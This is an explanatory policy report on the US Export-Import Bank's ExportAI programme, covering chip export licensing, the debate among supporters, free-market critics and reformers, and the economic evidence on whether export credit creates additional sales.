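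IAPS considered faster licensing one of the most valuable things the programme could offer. It estimated that the Export-Import Bank and DFC would not greatly increase the finance available to American companies even if they devoted all their spare capacity to AI. That probably understates the value of the money to a telecoms company in a poorer country, which can't borrow as easily as Microsoft can. But IAPS is right that licensing matters, because a buyer with plenty of cash may still be unable to get the chips.

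### When a chip sale needs a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls on advanced AI chips. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination and, increasingly, the buyer. Sales to many countries need no licence, but sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates required one when the administration made chip deals with them in May 2025.

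In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which exporters need a licence. It sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt in these countries if they meet certain reporting requirements.

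The same rule restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Exporters therefore have to investigate both their customers and the companies those customers serve. The bureau also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of Biden-era chip export controls that the government never enforced.

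Governments can also negotiate access. In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set out a deal to allow exports to Qatar of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars, far more than the Export-Import Bank approved for all industries in fiscal 2025. For a rich buyer like Qatar, permission to buy the chips probably matters far more than a loan.

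### One sale, four decisions

Suppose the telecoms company in the earlier example is Indonesian and its $200 million order includes advanced AI servers. The American seller wants the bank to guarantee the $170 million loan.

| Decision | Who makes it | Needed for any bank financing? | Needed for ExportAI's easier terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Secretary of Commerce | No | Yes |
| Export licence | Bureau of Industry and Security | Yes, if export controls require one for the sale | Yes, if export controls require one for the sale |
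| Credit review | Bank staff | Yes | Yes |
| Final approval | The bank's board, or staff for deals below $25 million | Yes | Yes |

A seller can get designation through a pre-set consortium that already has it, or by applying with an on-demand consortium for a particular sale. A seller that does neither can still ask the Export-Import Bank for a guarantee under the 2020 content rule.

The seller also needs an export licence because the buyer has its headquarters in Indonesia. It would need one even if the buyer paid in cash. An American cloud company that built the same data centre could use the exemption. Designation may move the licence application up the queue, but the bureau still has to consider the actual buyer. A pre-set consortium may not have known who that buyer would be when it applied to Commerce. The bank cannot sign the deal until the licence is granted.

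Meanwhile, the bank's staff review the telecoms company's credit and work out how much of the contract the bank can support. Designation can raise that amount. For a loan of this size, the bank must also notify Congress before the board's final vote.

If Commerce refuses designation, the buyer loses the easier content terms but may still get a smaller guarantee. Without the licence, the seller cannot ship the servers to Indonesia. If the bank turns down the telecoms company, the seller keeps its designation and licence, but the company has to borrow at home at 10% or find another lender.

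## What supporters, critics and reformers argue

Supporters of ExportAI would want the bank to guarantee the Indonesian telecoms company's loan, because otherwise a Chinese supplier might build the data centre and keep the customer for years. Free-market critics would leave the loan to private lenders and would take it as a warning if every lender refused. Reformers would want to know whether the company needs the guarantee and whether anyone will use the data centre.

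Few people in this debate have written about ExportAI itself. Most of the arguments are about the bank in general and come from the debate over renewing its charter. Others are about the Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program. House and Senate committees held hearings on the bank in March 2026, two months before its board voted for ExportAI.

### The case for lending

Supporters believe that a country's early choices about AI infrastructure will last. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded in 2021, makes this case at length and is one of the few outside groups to discuss ExportAI by name. The institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that the country whose technology has the most developers, software and users will win. Its main example is Nvidia. Researchers and programmers write for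 CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software, so they keep buying the chips that run it. PyTorch, the most popular open-source library for machine learning, runs on top of CUDA, so even free software can lead its users to Nvidia's hardware.

The institute also cites the history of mobile phones, in which the European cellular standard, GSM, beat the American standard, CDMA, although CDMA was technically better. More companies had adopted GSM, and it had over 90% of the market by 2014. The institute sees a similar danger for American AI in Africa, where the largest smartphone company, Transsion, began building models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into its phones in 2025.

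These examples are good evidence that early adoption can last, but weaker evidence that a loan for American servers will lead borrowers to use American models. The institute itself cites an estimate that Chinese open-weight models have reached as much as 30% penetration in the United States, where companies have better access to American chips and cloud services than anyone else. If that estimate is right, American hardware doesn't ensure that companies use American models even in the United States, and it may not do so in Indonesia either.

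Supporters' second argument is that EXIM financing helps American companies compete with Chinese rivals backed by their government. Jovanovic (2026), the bank's chairman, told the Senate Banking Committee in March that American companies face rivals whose governments use "massive state financing", subsidies and industrial policy to capture strategic industries. Foreign buyers compare financing as well as equipment, so if a Chinese seller offers ten years of credit and an American seller wants cash on delivery, the American may lose the sale even with better servers. When EXIM launched ExportAI in May, it promised to get trusted American technology into use abroad "before our competitors can gain ground".

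Business groups make the same argument for the bank as a whole. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) led a coalition that asked Congress in July for a long-term renewal of the charter. More than 300 organisations from all 50 states took part, according to NAM. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, welcomed the American AI Exports Program in October 2025, as Fang and Fu reported. The council's chief executive, Jason Oxman, said exporters could lead in AI only if they had access to global markets.

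Supporters also argue that the bank opens markets private lenders avoid, and that the government can do this without paying for whole projects. The America First Policy Institute notes that the US International Development Finance Corporation typically funds less than half of a project, with private investors funding the rest. The institute therefore thinks federal money can matter even though the five largest American builders of AI infrastructure plan to spend $660–690 billion in 2026.

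The institute still wants more money for the programme, and asks the president or Congress to reserve up to a quarter of the bank's and DFC's limits, about $75 billion, for AI exports. It fears that gas, nuclear and minerals projects will otherwise take up the bank's spare capacity, which Jovanovic has said he plans to use for them.

A reserve would not bring in borrowers, though. Congress already reserves part of the bank's capacity for the China and Transformational Exports Program, and most of that reserve is unused. The bank also has so much room left under its exposure cap that AI exporters need customers who want to borrow, and don't yet need protection from other industries' demand for financing. *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, a supportive opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that American companies must arrive with a complete, financed offer before foreign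 governments choose someone else, but that federal finance cannot replace the work of finding customers.

### The free-market case against

Critics usually call the bank's lending "corporate welfare," meaning that taxpayers take on risk for companies that could manage without help. Citizens Against Government Waste's *Export-Import Bank Should Not Be Reauthorized* (2026) names Boeing, Caterpillar, Halliburton, Dell and Chevron as profitable companies that have benefited from the bank and regularly borrow from private lenders. The group also objects to help for foreign buyers, including an $830 million loan guarantee for Air China, and wants the bank's charter to lapse.

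Small businesses accounted for 87.7% of the bank's transactions in fiscal 2025 but only 19.4% of the money, according to the Congressional Research Service, so supporters and critics can each cite a figure on who benefits. ExportAI will probably shift more of the money to large companies, since a full-stack package needs expensive hardware that few companies make. Smaller firms can join a consortium, but the biggest contracts will still go to the companies that sell chips and servers.

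The criticism most relevant to AI comes from Veronique de Rugy, a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University. In National Review's *Congress Rewards Mediocrity* (2026), she argues that a shortage of finance never held back the industries Congress wanted the bank to support. Her example is AI, where she writes that investors' main worry is that there is too much private capital for too few viable projects. She was writing in March about the bank in general, before ExportAI existed, but her argument applies equally to ExportAI.

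De Rugy's evidence is the record of the China and Transformational Exports Program. By 2024, after five years, it had lent $5.9 billion, or 22% of the $27 billion Congress intended. She accepts that the rules on US content and defaults put off some applicants, and says others could get money more easily from the Department of Energy. But she thinks the program failed mainly because companies in these industries didn't need the bank.

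Critics also say that export credit distorts investment. Lenders see a borrower with a guarantee as safe, so they lend it money that might otherwise have gone to a better project without one. Guarantees can also divert goods. If Nvidia can already sell every advanced chip its suppliers make, a guarantee for a buyer in Nairobi changes who gets the chips but not how many Nvidia sells. The guaranteed loan would then create few American jobs, though it could still serve the foreign policy aim of getting Kenya to use American technology.

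Bryan Riley, who runs the free trade programme at the National Taxpayers Union, argues in *Congress Should Review Export-Import Bank Mission Creep* (2026) that the bank exists to take credit risks that private lenders refuse. He wants the bank to use an accounting method that would show taxpayers more of the cost of that risk. He also says the bank has drifted from its purpose, because since 2022 it has financed factories in the United States that produce mainly for the domestic market.

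Riley's complaint and the one about Boeing and Chevron can both be true of a portfolio that mixes safe and risky borrowers. They are hard to apply to the same loan, because a borrower that could easily get a private loan is probably not much of a risk to taxpayers. A critic of the Indonesian company's loan, for example, has to decide which complaint applies.

Most other free-market criticism also predates ExportAI. The Congressional Research Service lists critiques of the bank from the Cato Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Americans for Prosperity, all dated 2019 to 2025. The Cato critique is a March 2025 paper by Chris Edwards on corporate welfare across the whole federal budget.

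Congress seems less hostile to the bank than it was in 2013 and 2014, when some members proposed winding it down and moving its functions to the Treasury. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says American politics has since shifted markedly towards accepting economic intervention. At the Senate hearing in March, Senator Bernie Moreno asked whether Congress should consider making the bank's charter permanent. But at the two March hearings members also asked whether Project Vault, the minerals reserve that the bank is financing, would leave out small businesses, and whether officials or their families, including President Trump's, could profit from it. Those questions could apply equally well to the AI export programme, in which the Commerce Secretary picks the packages.

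### How each side answers the other

Supporters have a good answer to de Rugy's point about plentiful capital. Investors are eager to fund Microsoft, but that does little for a telecoms company in Indonesia that pays 10% interest on a loan. Critics can reply that the company doesn't need its own data centre, because it could rent computing power from an American cloud provider that builds one with its own money. American companies already account for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. But only 33 countries had any public cloud capacity for AI in mid-2025, so in many places there is nothing local to rent.

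Critics would rather negotiate an end to export subsidies than match China's, which would save everyone money if it worked. Riley notes that Congress has been calling for such negotiations since Jimmy Carter was president, and de Rugy says they have produced nothing. Talks that included China stopped in 2020 over transparency and other issues, according to the Congressional Research Service. Supporters can reasonably say that an American exporter losing a sale this year can't wait for a treaty. The critics' best response is that a buyer who took a Chinese loan may have chosen the Chinese supplier for other reasons.

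An economic reply to the charge of distortion is that if exporters are short of credit, capital is already misallocated, and public finance can improve matters. Kabir (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Capital Misallocation in Exporting*, finds that easing exporters' financial constraints can raise output and improve the allocation of capital even in countries with developed financial markets. This strengthens the case for lending to small exporters more than the case for Nvidia, which has plenty of cash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Support for the Export-Import Bank* answers the charge of waste by saying that the bank is "not a cost to taxpayers", a claim that depends partly on the accounting method that Riley disputes.

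The two sides also explain the bank's small China program differently. De Rugy thinks companies had little need for the money. Supporters and many reformers think companies wanted it but the rules made it hard to get. ExportAI could help settle this, because it loosens one of those rules for AI. If Commerce has designated dozens of packages and the bank still receives few applications after a year or two, de Rugy's explanation will be more plausible. A surge in lending would be evidence against her view of demand, but it wouldn't show that the buyers had no other way to pay.

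### The reformers' alternatives

Reformers agree that the United States should help spread its AI abroad but think the government has designed the help badly. Winter-Levy and Tawil argue that the administration should treat the exports programme as economic statecraft and not use it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. IFP has the most detailed plan, which it wrote in December 2025 in response to the Commerce Department's request for comments. That was before Commerce called for proposals and well before ExportAI.

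IFP argues that federal lending is too small to steer the AI industry, so it wants to use the money where a small amount of support could persuade a buyer to choose an American supplier. It puts the combined authorised funding of the bank and DFC at about $305 billion over six years, less than half of the $650 billion that it expects the largest American cloud companies to invest in AI in 2026 alone.

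That means favouring contested markets. IFP looked for countries with more than 50 million people and a projected GDP above $150 billion in 2030. The countries also had to be hedging between Washington and Beijing and score at least 50% on the technology part of the China Index, a measure of Chinese influence. Eleven countries met the criteria. IFP removed Mexico, where the United States already has strong leverage, and Pakistan, which it thought might be too close to China. It also advises against subsidising sales to Europe or the Gulf, where American companies are already strong or expanding quickly, and leaves out India for a similar reason.

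Commerce's call for proposals gives some preference to contested markets but allows packages for any country. A supporter of the current design could reply to IFP that the bank has to wait for applications and can't send money to Brazil just because Brazil is strategically important. Contested markets may also have weaker borrowers, and IFP accepts that several of its priority countries are in Southeast Asia, a major route for moving chips to China. The Indonesian company's location would put it high on IFP's list but would also make its loan difficult.

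#### Cloud services

IFP wants the government to support cloud services run by American companies, and ideally to prefer them to hardware sales in countries that are not close allies. A cloud provider can often start serving a customer from an existing data centre, while building a new one takes years. The provider can also add capacity as demand grows. The customer keeps paying for American software along with the chips, which gives a Chinese company less opportunity to put its own software on American hardware. The provider can also check who its customers are and cut off their access, which a company cannot do once it has sold and shipped its chips.

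The Commerce Department has since counted cloud services as part of the hardware layer, so this proposal has partly succeeded. It suits the bank less well, because large American cloud companies can borrow cheaply without a guarantee. The exports that give the US government the most control may therefore be the ones that least need the bank's credit. The bank could be more useful by supporting smaller American operators, or by insuring cloud companies against nonpayment by foreign customers.

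Foreign governments may not want an American company in charge either. IFP reports that many are trying to avoid dependence on any single supplier, and it advises American officials to stop talking about "dominance" in sales abroad. The America First Policy Institute, by contrast, sees lasting dependence on American technology as the main benefit of the programme. IFP also wants to keep customers, but it thinks they will sign up only if they feel free to switch suppliers later. It suggests putting American-run data centres inside the customer's country and using confidential computing, a hardware method that protects data while a chip is processing it.

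#### Smaller packages

IFP bases its warning about size on a planned data centre in Kenya. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced the 1-gigawatt project in May 2024. The American and Kenyan governments backed it. By September 2025 construction had reportedly not begun, in part because there wasn't enough commercial demand.

IFP would let companies offer much smaller packages, including what it calls "AI in a box", a bundle of hardware and software that a ministry or hospital could run on its own premises. Chinese companies already sell similar products, though mostly within China. A customer that outgrew its first box could buy more equipment or move to a full data centre.

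This advice suits a lender, since a half-empty data centre will struggle to repay its loan. Smaller deals would also be quicker to approve, because the bank's staff can decide on those below $25 million without a board vote. But lending $1 billion in loans of $20 million would take fifty credit reviews instead of one, and IFP itself warns that a large number of small deals may be more than the government can handle.

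#### The consortium rule

Many large American companies could supply a whole package themselves. IFP sees no reason to make them find partners, and thinks the consortium rule creates confusion about who leads and who bears any losses. IFP would let American companies apply alone and keep the rule for proposals with foreign members, so that taxpayers don't support a mainly foreign group.

Commerce kept the consortium requirement but made it looser than IFP had feared. One company may fill several layers of a package, so a large company can come close to applying alone, though it must still present its offer as a consortium's. The remaining burden probably falls mostly on specialised firms that can't fill a whole package and don't already know suitable partners.

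#### Measuring use

Governments like to announce the value of a deal or the planned size of a data centre. IFP wants Commerce to track what happens afterwards:

- how long a data centre takes to start serving customers
- how much of its computing capacity customers use
- how much capacity the companies build compared with their plans
- whether customers renew their cloud contracts
- whether the project makes a profit without further government money

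By these measures, a small deployment with growing use would count for more than a gigawatt project that nobody builds.

IFP also wants to estimate additionality. One simple method it suggests is to give the government credit for a project's computing power in proportion to its share of the financing. A government that put $1 into a $10 billion data centre would then get almost no credit, which seems right. But the method fails in more ordinary cases. The bank would guarantee 85% of the price of the Indonesian company's servers and get 85% of the credit, even if the company would have bought the same servers with a 10% loan from a local bank. A small guarantee would get too little credit if the project would have failed without it. IFP points to the more detailed methods that development banks use, and Commerce would need something closer to those.

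#### Changing the bank itself

Other reformers think the bank's own rules are the problem. Afreen Akhter, a former visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *The U.S. Export-Import Bank Was Built for a Different Era* (2026) that Congress gave the bank a strategic mission in 2019 but left it with the habits of a cautious lender. Akhter proposes a separate account for deals that serve the national interest, with a reserve to absorb losses. Australia's export credit agency has such an account, and the Australian government bears the losses on it. Akhter would also abolish the default-rate cap and let the bank pay more for specialist staff.

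Akhter and Harrington (2026) both wrote about the bank as a whole before ExportAI launched, Akhter a month before and Harrington ten days before. Harrington's *EXIM's Competitiveness Gap and the Case for Reform* draws on the bank's annual survey of exporters and lenders, in which 64% of respondents rated the bank less competitive than foreign export credit agencies. American Affairs' *Revitalizing the Export-Import Bank for Great Power Competition* goes further and proposes that Congress turn the bank from a tool for supporting jobs through exports into an instrument of industrial strategy.

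ExportAI moves a little in this direction by giving better terms to exports that the government has found to be in the national interest. But it doesn't include Akhter's loss reserve, and a bank officer considering a risky AI loan still has to worry about the default-rate cap. Free-market critics would see the reserve as an admission that the loans will lose money. Akhter would presumably reply that some strategic deals are worth a loss, and that it is better to set money aside for them openly.

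### US content and American jobs

Supporters disagree about how freely the bank should finance foreign parts. Exporters want looser rules. The machinists' union, IAM (2026), also wants Congress to renew and strengthen the bank, but it sees the rules on US content as the way the bank ensures its money supports American jobs. According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents of looser rules fear the change would reduce the bank's support for American workers and encourage companies to put their factories abroad.

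The hypothetical $380 million data-centre sale shows what the union could lose. The amount the bank can lend rises across the three sets of rules, but the equipment's US content stays at $200 million. The last column assumes, as before, that ExportAI counts servers shipped directly from Taiwan.

| | Ordinary rules | 2020 rule | ExportAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the bank can finance | $200 million | $242 million | $323 million |
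| US content in the sale | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| US content per dollar financed | $1.00 | $0.83 | $0.62 |

If the buyer would have gone ahead under the 2020 rule, the extra $81 million of financing supports no additional American work. But suppose ten such buyers are considering a purchase, and only six can find the $138 million that the 2020 rule leaves each of them to pay. The bank then finances about $1.45 billion, and the sales contain $1.2 billion of US content. If ExportAI lets all ten buy, the bank finances $3.23 billion and US content rises by two-thirds to $2 billion, although each dollar of financing supports less of it than before.

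The union's measure, jobs per dollar lent, matters most when the bank is short of money to lend. The bank has plenty of room under its exposure cap, so it can finance servers from Taiwan without reducing its support for a tractor factory in Iowa. The money Congress provides for riskier loans is much scarcer. If AI loans draw on that money, a tractor exporter with a risky customer could lose out on financing.

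Akhter doubts that the bank should count content this way. She calls the idea that more US content means more American jobs "untested". In fields such as semiconductors, some critical parts come only from abroad, while American companies may do the design, engineering and long-term servicing. Some foreign export credit agencies accept much less domestic content, and others look at the wider benefit to the economy. Akhter would keep content as one part of the test but judge a deal by the jobs it supports, so an exporter with low US content could submit a plan showing how the sale would create and sustain jobs.

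The bank counts an exporter's profit as US content, which is another reason to doubt the measure for AI hardware and supports the union's argument. A large part of an AI chip's price is profit and research, and a dollar of profit probably supports fewer jobs than a dollar spent assembling servers in Texas. The 62 cents in the example could therefore overstate the American work in the sale.

The concern about factories abroad also has some merit. Under the 2020 rule, a company that assembled its servers in the United States could get more financing for its customers than one that shipped them from Taiwan. ExportAI appears to remove much of that advantage. Commerce's 51% test for American-made hardware restores some of it, though how much depends on how often Commerce makes exceptions.

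The America First Policy Institute says AI exports will bring manufacturing back to the United States, but it also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's figure that Taiwan makes 97% of advanced AI chips. Until American plants can make many more of these chips, higher exports of American-designed chips will mostly mean more work for factories in Taiwan. The jobs in the United States will be in design, software, cooling equipment and other parts of the export package, and few members of the machinists' union are likely to work in design or software.

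Under Akhter's job plans, exporters would provide more evidence about American workers, whereas under ExportAI they provide shorter statements about content. The bank could combine the two approaches by collecting less paperwork on each component and checking later whether the promised jobs existed. That would require staff, and Akhter says the bank has just over 300, many of them close to retirement.

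### The facts in dispute

Some of this is a disagreement about what governments should do, and no study will settle it. A critic who thinks the state should never favour one company's customers will oppose ExportAI even if it works. But much of the argument depends on facts:

- **Would the sale have happened anyway?** If AI buyers can usually find private money, the bank adds few jobs and wins few customers. If they can't, de Rugy's main objection fails.
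- **Do Chinese loans decide who wins AI contracts?** Cheaper American credit would do little against a Chinese supplier that wins on price, or in a market where the American seller can't get an export licence.
- **Do customers stay with their first supplier?** The case for acting quickly is much weaker if a country can change its models, or later its chips, at little cost.
- **Can officials choose projects that people will use, and keep the chips secure?** IFP's plan assumes that they can, given better rules and measurements.
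- **Will the fees cover the losses?** A programme that pays for itself needs only modest benefits to be worthwhile, while one that loses money has to show that American exports or influence abroad justify the cost.

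## Does export credit create sales that would not happen anyway?

The $10.1 billion of exports that the Export-Import Bank says it supported in fiscal 2025 includes sales that the buyers would have paid for some other way. Additional sales are only those that would have fallen through without the bank's support. Economists can observe the Indonesian telecoms company buying servers with a guarantee but not what it would have done without one, so they have to find a proxy for that outcome.

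The best available evidence comes from 2015 to 2019, when the bank lost most of its power to lend. Most studies of that period find that export credit adds some sales, mainly where buyers or sellers struggle to borrow. Estimates range from roughly no added sales for Boeing, on average, to about $4.50 of added exports per dollar of financing across all products.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

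Exporters that receive financing differ from the start from those that do not, so comparing their sales does not show how much the financing added. *Synthetic Blips* (2022), a statistics paper, describes how South Korea's two export credit agencies choose firms. One checks the credit of exporters and their foreign buyers, and the other checks financial stability and contract documents. Firms that pass these checks would probably outsell the rest even without financing.

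Winning an order can also lead an exporter to seek financing, so financing and exports can rise together even if the financing creates no sales. Kurban (2021), in *Does Public Financing Support Increase Exports?*, argues that this can make an agency look more effective than it is. Researchers can also underestimate the bank's effect. The bank is supposed to take deals that private lenders refuse, so its customers may be selling in unusually difficult markets.

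According to audited data from the US Trade and Development Agency, cited by IFP, each dollar the agency spent in fiscal 2024 generated $231 of American exports. An auditor can confirm that the exports happened, but it is much harder to confirm that they would not have happened without the agency's spending.

### Four years without a working board

The bank's charter expired on 1 July 2015 during a fight between the Republican Congress and President Obama, and Congress did not renew it until December. Even then, the bank could not approve long-term deals above $10 million. Only the board could approve those, and it needed three members to vote but had only two, because two directors' terms had ended that summer. Obama nominated a new member in January 2016, but Richard Shelby, the Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, opposed the president's nominees. The board had no quorum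 until May 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Small deals continued after Congress renewed the charter, even though the bank's board lacked a quorum. The bank could still insure a $2 million shipment, but it could not approve a loan guarantee of the previous average size, $53 million. *Who Benefits from the Export-Import Bank Aid?* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) reports that guarantees fell from 56% of the value of the bank's support in 2014 to less than 3% in 2016. Total support fell from $19 billion to $4 billion over the same period. Exporters kept applying, and $40 billion of applications were waiting when the board regained its quorum.

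The episode is useful to economists because politics caused it, not a slump in the industries that used the bank. If exports of the bank's usual products fell after mid-2015 and similar exports did not, the loss of credit is a plausible cause.

### The largest estimate

Poorya Kabir, Adrien Matray, Karsten Müller and Chenzi Xu have published several versions of the most detailed study since January 2024. *EXIM's Exit* (Matray, Müller and colleagues, 2025) measures how much financing each American product received from 2007 to 2010, relative to its exports. It then compares American exports with exports of the same product from nine other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, to the same destination in the same year. If Brazil bought fewer turbines from every country in 2016, the comparison removes that shared drop and leaves any extra fall in purchases from the United States.

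American exports fell by $4.49 for each dollar of financing that disappeared. The gap first appeared in 2015. Kabir and the same co-authors report the same figure in the August 2026 version. However, the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range of about $1.35 to $7.63. With the study's strictest controls, the estimate rises to $5.13 and the range widens to about $0.66 to $9.60.

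They also found that publicly traded firms that had used the bank lost 12% of their revenue and 10% of their jobs compared with other exporters in the same industry. Their physical capital, such as buildings and machinery, shrank by 14%. The revenue result hardly changed when the economists removed the ten firms that relied most on the bank, including Boeing. Firms that had received large loans, the kind most likely to need the board's approval, lost about 10% more revenue than the bank's other customers. The first version of the study, by Kabir, Matray and colleagues (2024), estimated a larger loss, an 18% fall in global sales, according to Cai in *Energy Considerations for EXIM Reauthorization*.

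Export losses were about twice as large in countries with weak courts, high perceived risk or underdeveloped banking. Among the bank's customers, those with signs of trouble raising money, such as heavy debt, cut investment the most.

#### Did the bank send capital to the right firms?

Critics charge that export credit distorts investment. Matray and colleagues tested this using the marginal revenue product of capital, the extra revenue a firm would earn from one more dollar of capital. If one exporter would earn $5 from another dollar of machinery and a second would earn $1, moving a dollar from the second to the first would raise output. A gap that persists suggests that the first firm cannot get the money it could use.

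The economists approximated this measure by dividing each firm's revenue by its physical capital, then split each industry at the median. During the lapse, the bank's customers above the median cut investment by 17% relative to similar firms that had not used the bank. Customers below the median cut it by 6%, which could be due to chance. The lapse therefore hurt the firms that could have used capital best, which implies that the bank had been improving the allocation of capital.

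The reasoning is sound if revenue per dollar of capital is a good measure, but that figure can also be high because a firm takes more risk or uses different technology. The economists checked for this by tracking changes within each firm and by comparing firms with similar size or share-price risk, and the pattern held. But their data cover only listed companies, and they accept that the bank may have worsened the allocation of capital once private firms are included. They also concede that the weak response of firms below the median fits the critics' complaint that some customers didn't need the help.

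The 2026 version adds a theory of the effects on national welfare. Closing the bank could bring some benefit by moving capital to firms that sell at home. Kabir and his co-authors find no sign that this shift, or changes in the prices of American exports and imports, made up for the losses.

#### Why a dollar of credit might be worth $4.49

Exporters typically need 20 to 25 cents of working capital for each dollar of foreign sales, so a firm that loses a dollar of credit might have to give up $4 or $5 of sales. This explanation suits the working capital guarantee, which helps an exporter buy materials, but is much less suited to a loan to a foreign buyer. If a $100 million sale collapses because the buyer cannot get an $85 million loan, exports fall by only $1.18 for each dollar not lent. Any larger fall must come from further damage, such as lost repeat orders or the exporter shrinking its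 whole business.

Matray and colleagues reply that the money reaches the exporter whether the exporter or the buyer formally borrows it, and their estimates for loans and insurance were very similar. Benmelech and Monteiro are unconvinced, pointing out that only a small share of the bank's support directly lowers American firms' own cost of credit. They also note that, in an earlier version of the paper, exporters' sales fell by as much as 17% although the bank had supported only 5% of those sales.

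ExportAI's largest deals will probably be long loans to foreign buyers of expensive equipment. For those deals, $1.18 is a better guide than $4.49 to the most that a dollar of lending could add directly.

### Smaller effects from the same lapse

Kurban studied the same lapse and found a much smaller effect. The study compared each industry that had relied heavily on the bank with a group of American industries that had never used it, weighted to match the path of the industry's exports before 2015. Exports from the average affected industry then fell 2.2% behind its comparison group. That equals 56 cents of lost exports per dollar of lost support, or about 13,800 export-related jobs a year. If all the support had been loans covering 85% of the sale price, slightly under half of the financed sales would have disappeared.

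Kurban also found that the industries with the most support were not, on average, significantly more short of finance than the others. So the bank may have lent a lot of money where it made little difference.

The two main estimates differ by a factor of eight, although the range for the strictest version of the larger one almost reaches 56 cents. Each depends on its comparison group. Kurban's estimate would be wrong if something else hit the supported industries in 2015 but not the industries they were compared with, and the larger estimate would be wrong if something else hit American makers of the supported products but not their German or Japanese rivals. The second risk seems smaller in industries such as machinery, where foreign rivals face the same world demand, but neither study can rule out such a shock.

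#### Boeing and its customers

Boeing was the bank's largest beneficiary, accounting for 35% of its support before the lapse. In 2014 the bank's guarantees financed about $7 billion of Boeing's $60 billion in commercial aircraft sales. Benmelech and Monteiro used 14,446 orders placed between 2013 and 2018 to compare airlines that already flew Boeing aircraft with airlines that flew none. After the guarantees stopped, airlines with Boeing fleets were on average no less likely to choose Boeing. In an earlier version of the study, Benmelech and Monteiro (2023) described a modest decline.

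Airlines in developing countries became 11 percentage points less likely to choose Boeing, a drop of about 30%. Demand fell by 69% among airlines that held little cash. Airlines in rich countries had received about half of the support, but they switched to private loans and kept buying. The economists estimate that moving all of their share to airlines in poorer countries would have raised Boeing's orders by 16%.

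They warn against applying the result to every exporter. Boeing has one real competitor, so it may have had room to cut prices when the guarantees ended. Aircraft are also excellent collateral and can fly for 25 to 30 years, so an airline can borrow against them fairly cheaply or wait for the bank to reopen.

#### Other evidence

Natasha Agarwal and Zheng Wang matched the bank's approvals with exports by country and industry in *Does the US EXIM Bank really promote US exports?* (2018). They found the bank generally ineffective at promoting exports, though results were better outside aerospace. Their study doesn't use the lapse, so it is more vulnerable to the problems of simple comparison.

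Research from other countries is mixed too. Matray and colleagues single out two studies for their causal evidence. In Sweden, economists used the cut-off in an export credit agency's marketing campaign to compare similar firms, and found that the agency's guarantees raised exports. In Pakistan, a subsidised credit programme gave most of its money to listed companies and raised their profits but not their investment, as critics of "corporate welfare" would predict.

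### From aircraft to AI servers

The telecoms company in Indonesia looks more like an airline with little cash than an American exporter with little cash. Nvidia looks a lot like Boeing, because it has a strong market position and can help its customers find financing. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that it would work with six large finance firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, on vehicles worth more than $500 billion to finance AI infrastructure, according to *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent* (Stan, 2026). A buyer that these firms want to lend to would probably buy the chips without Export-Import Bank financing.

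A guarantee should matter more for servers than for aircraft. A lender can repossess an aircraft and lease it to another airline, but servers in a Jakarta data centre lose much of their value within a few years, so private lenders should be warier of financing them. An airline can also keep flying its old aircraft while it waits for credit, whereas a telecoms company that waits three years for servers may lose its customers to a cloud provider.

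A small American cybersecurity firm that cannot afford to wait six months for payment might turn down foreign orders if it had no insurance or working capital guarantee. The argument that a dollar of credit supports several dollars of sales fits small sellers like this far better than it fits Nvidia.

Credit can only add a sale if credit is what the sale lacks:

| What stands in the way | Likely effect of a guarantee |
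|---|---|
| The buyer cannot borrow at a rate it can afford | An added sale |
| Nothing, because another lender or the seller would provide the money | A cheaper purchase, but no added sale |
| Chip factories are already at full capacity | Chips move from one buyer to another |
| The site lacks reliable electricity | Little until the power arrives |
| The exporter has no licence for the chips | None, because the bank cannot sign the deal |
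| The data centre would have too few customers | Perhaps an added sale, followed by a default |

A shortage of chips would also distort the export statistics. If a guarantee diverts chips from a buyer in Texas to one in Kenya, American exports rise even though Nvidia sells no more chips. If the chips would otherwise have gone to Germany, exports don't rise.

Stan argues that capital and public consent have replaced chips as the main limits on building data centres. If so, more AI sales depend on credit than a year or two ago. The argument rests on three news stories from a 48-hour period, which is thin support. But one of them reports that Saudi Arabia's planned data centres need more debt than Saudi banks can supply, so even a rich country can run short of local credit. A Saudi developer may still find it easier to borrow abroad than a Kenyan one would.

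The last row of the table shows that an additional loan is not necessarily a good one. If every private lender refuses to finance a data centre because it would stand half empty, a government loan for it is entirely additional but still a bad loan.

### How small the bank is beside private AI investment

IFP's $305 billion for the bank and DFC, spread evenly over six years, comes to about $51 billion a year, or 8% of the AI investment IFP expects from large American cloud companies in 2026.

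The share would reach 8% only if both agencies spent everything on AI. The Export-Import Bank expects to approve $15 billion for all industries in fiscal 2027, which is only about 2% of the cloud companies' investment. ExportAI is therefore very unlikely to change how much AI infrastructure the world builds.

Export credit could still change who builds cloud capacity in a particular country. Where there is no local capacity, a few loans the size of the Indonesian company's could finance much of the market.

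#### Project Vault and other claims on the money

The $10 billion loan for Project Vault, the minerals reserve, is the largest in the bank's history and exceeds the total the bank approved in fiscal 2025. Private investors are due to add $2 billion. The money pays for a domestic stockpile, so nobody can judge the loan by the exports it adds.

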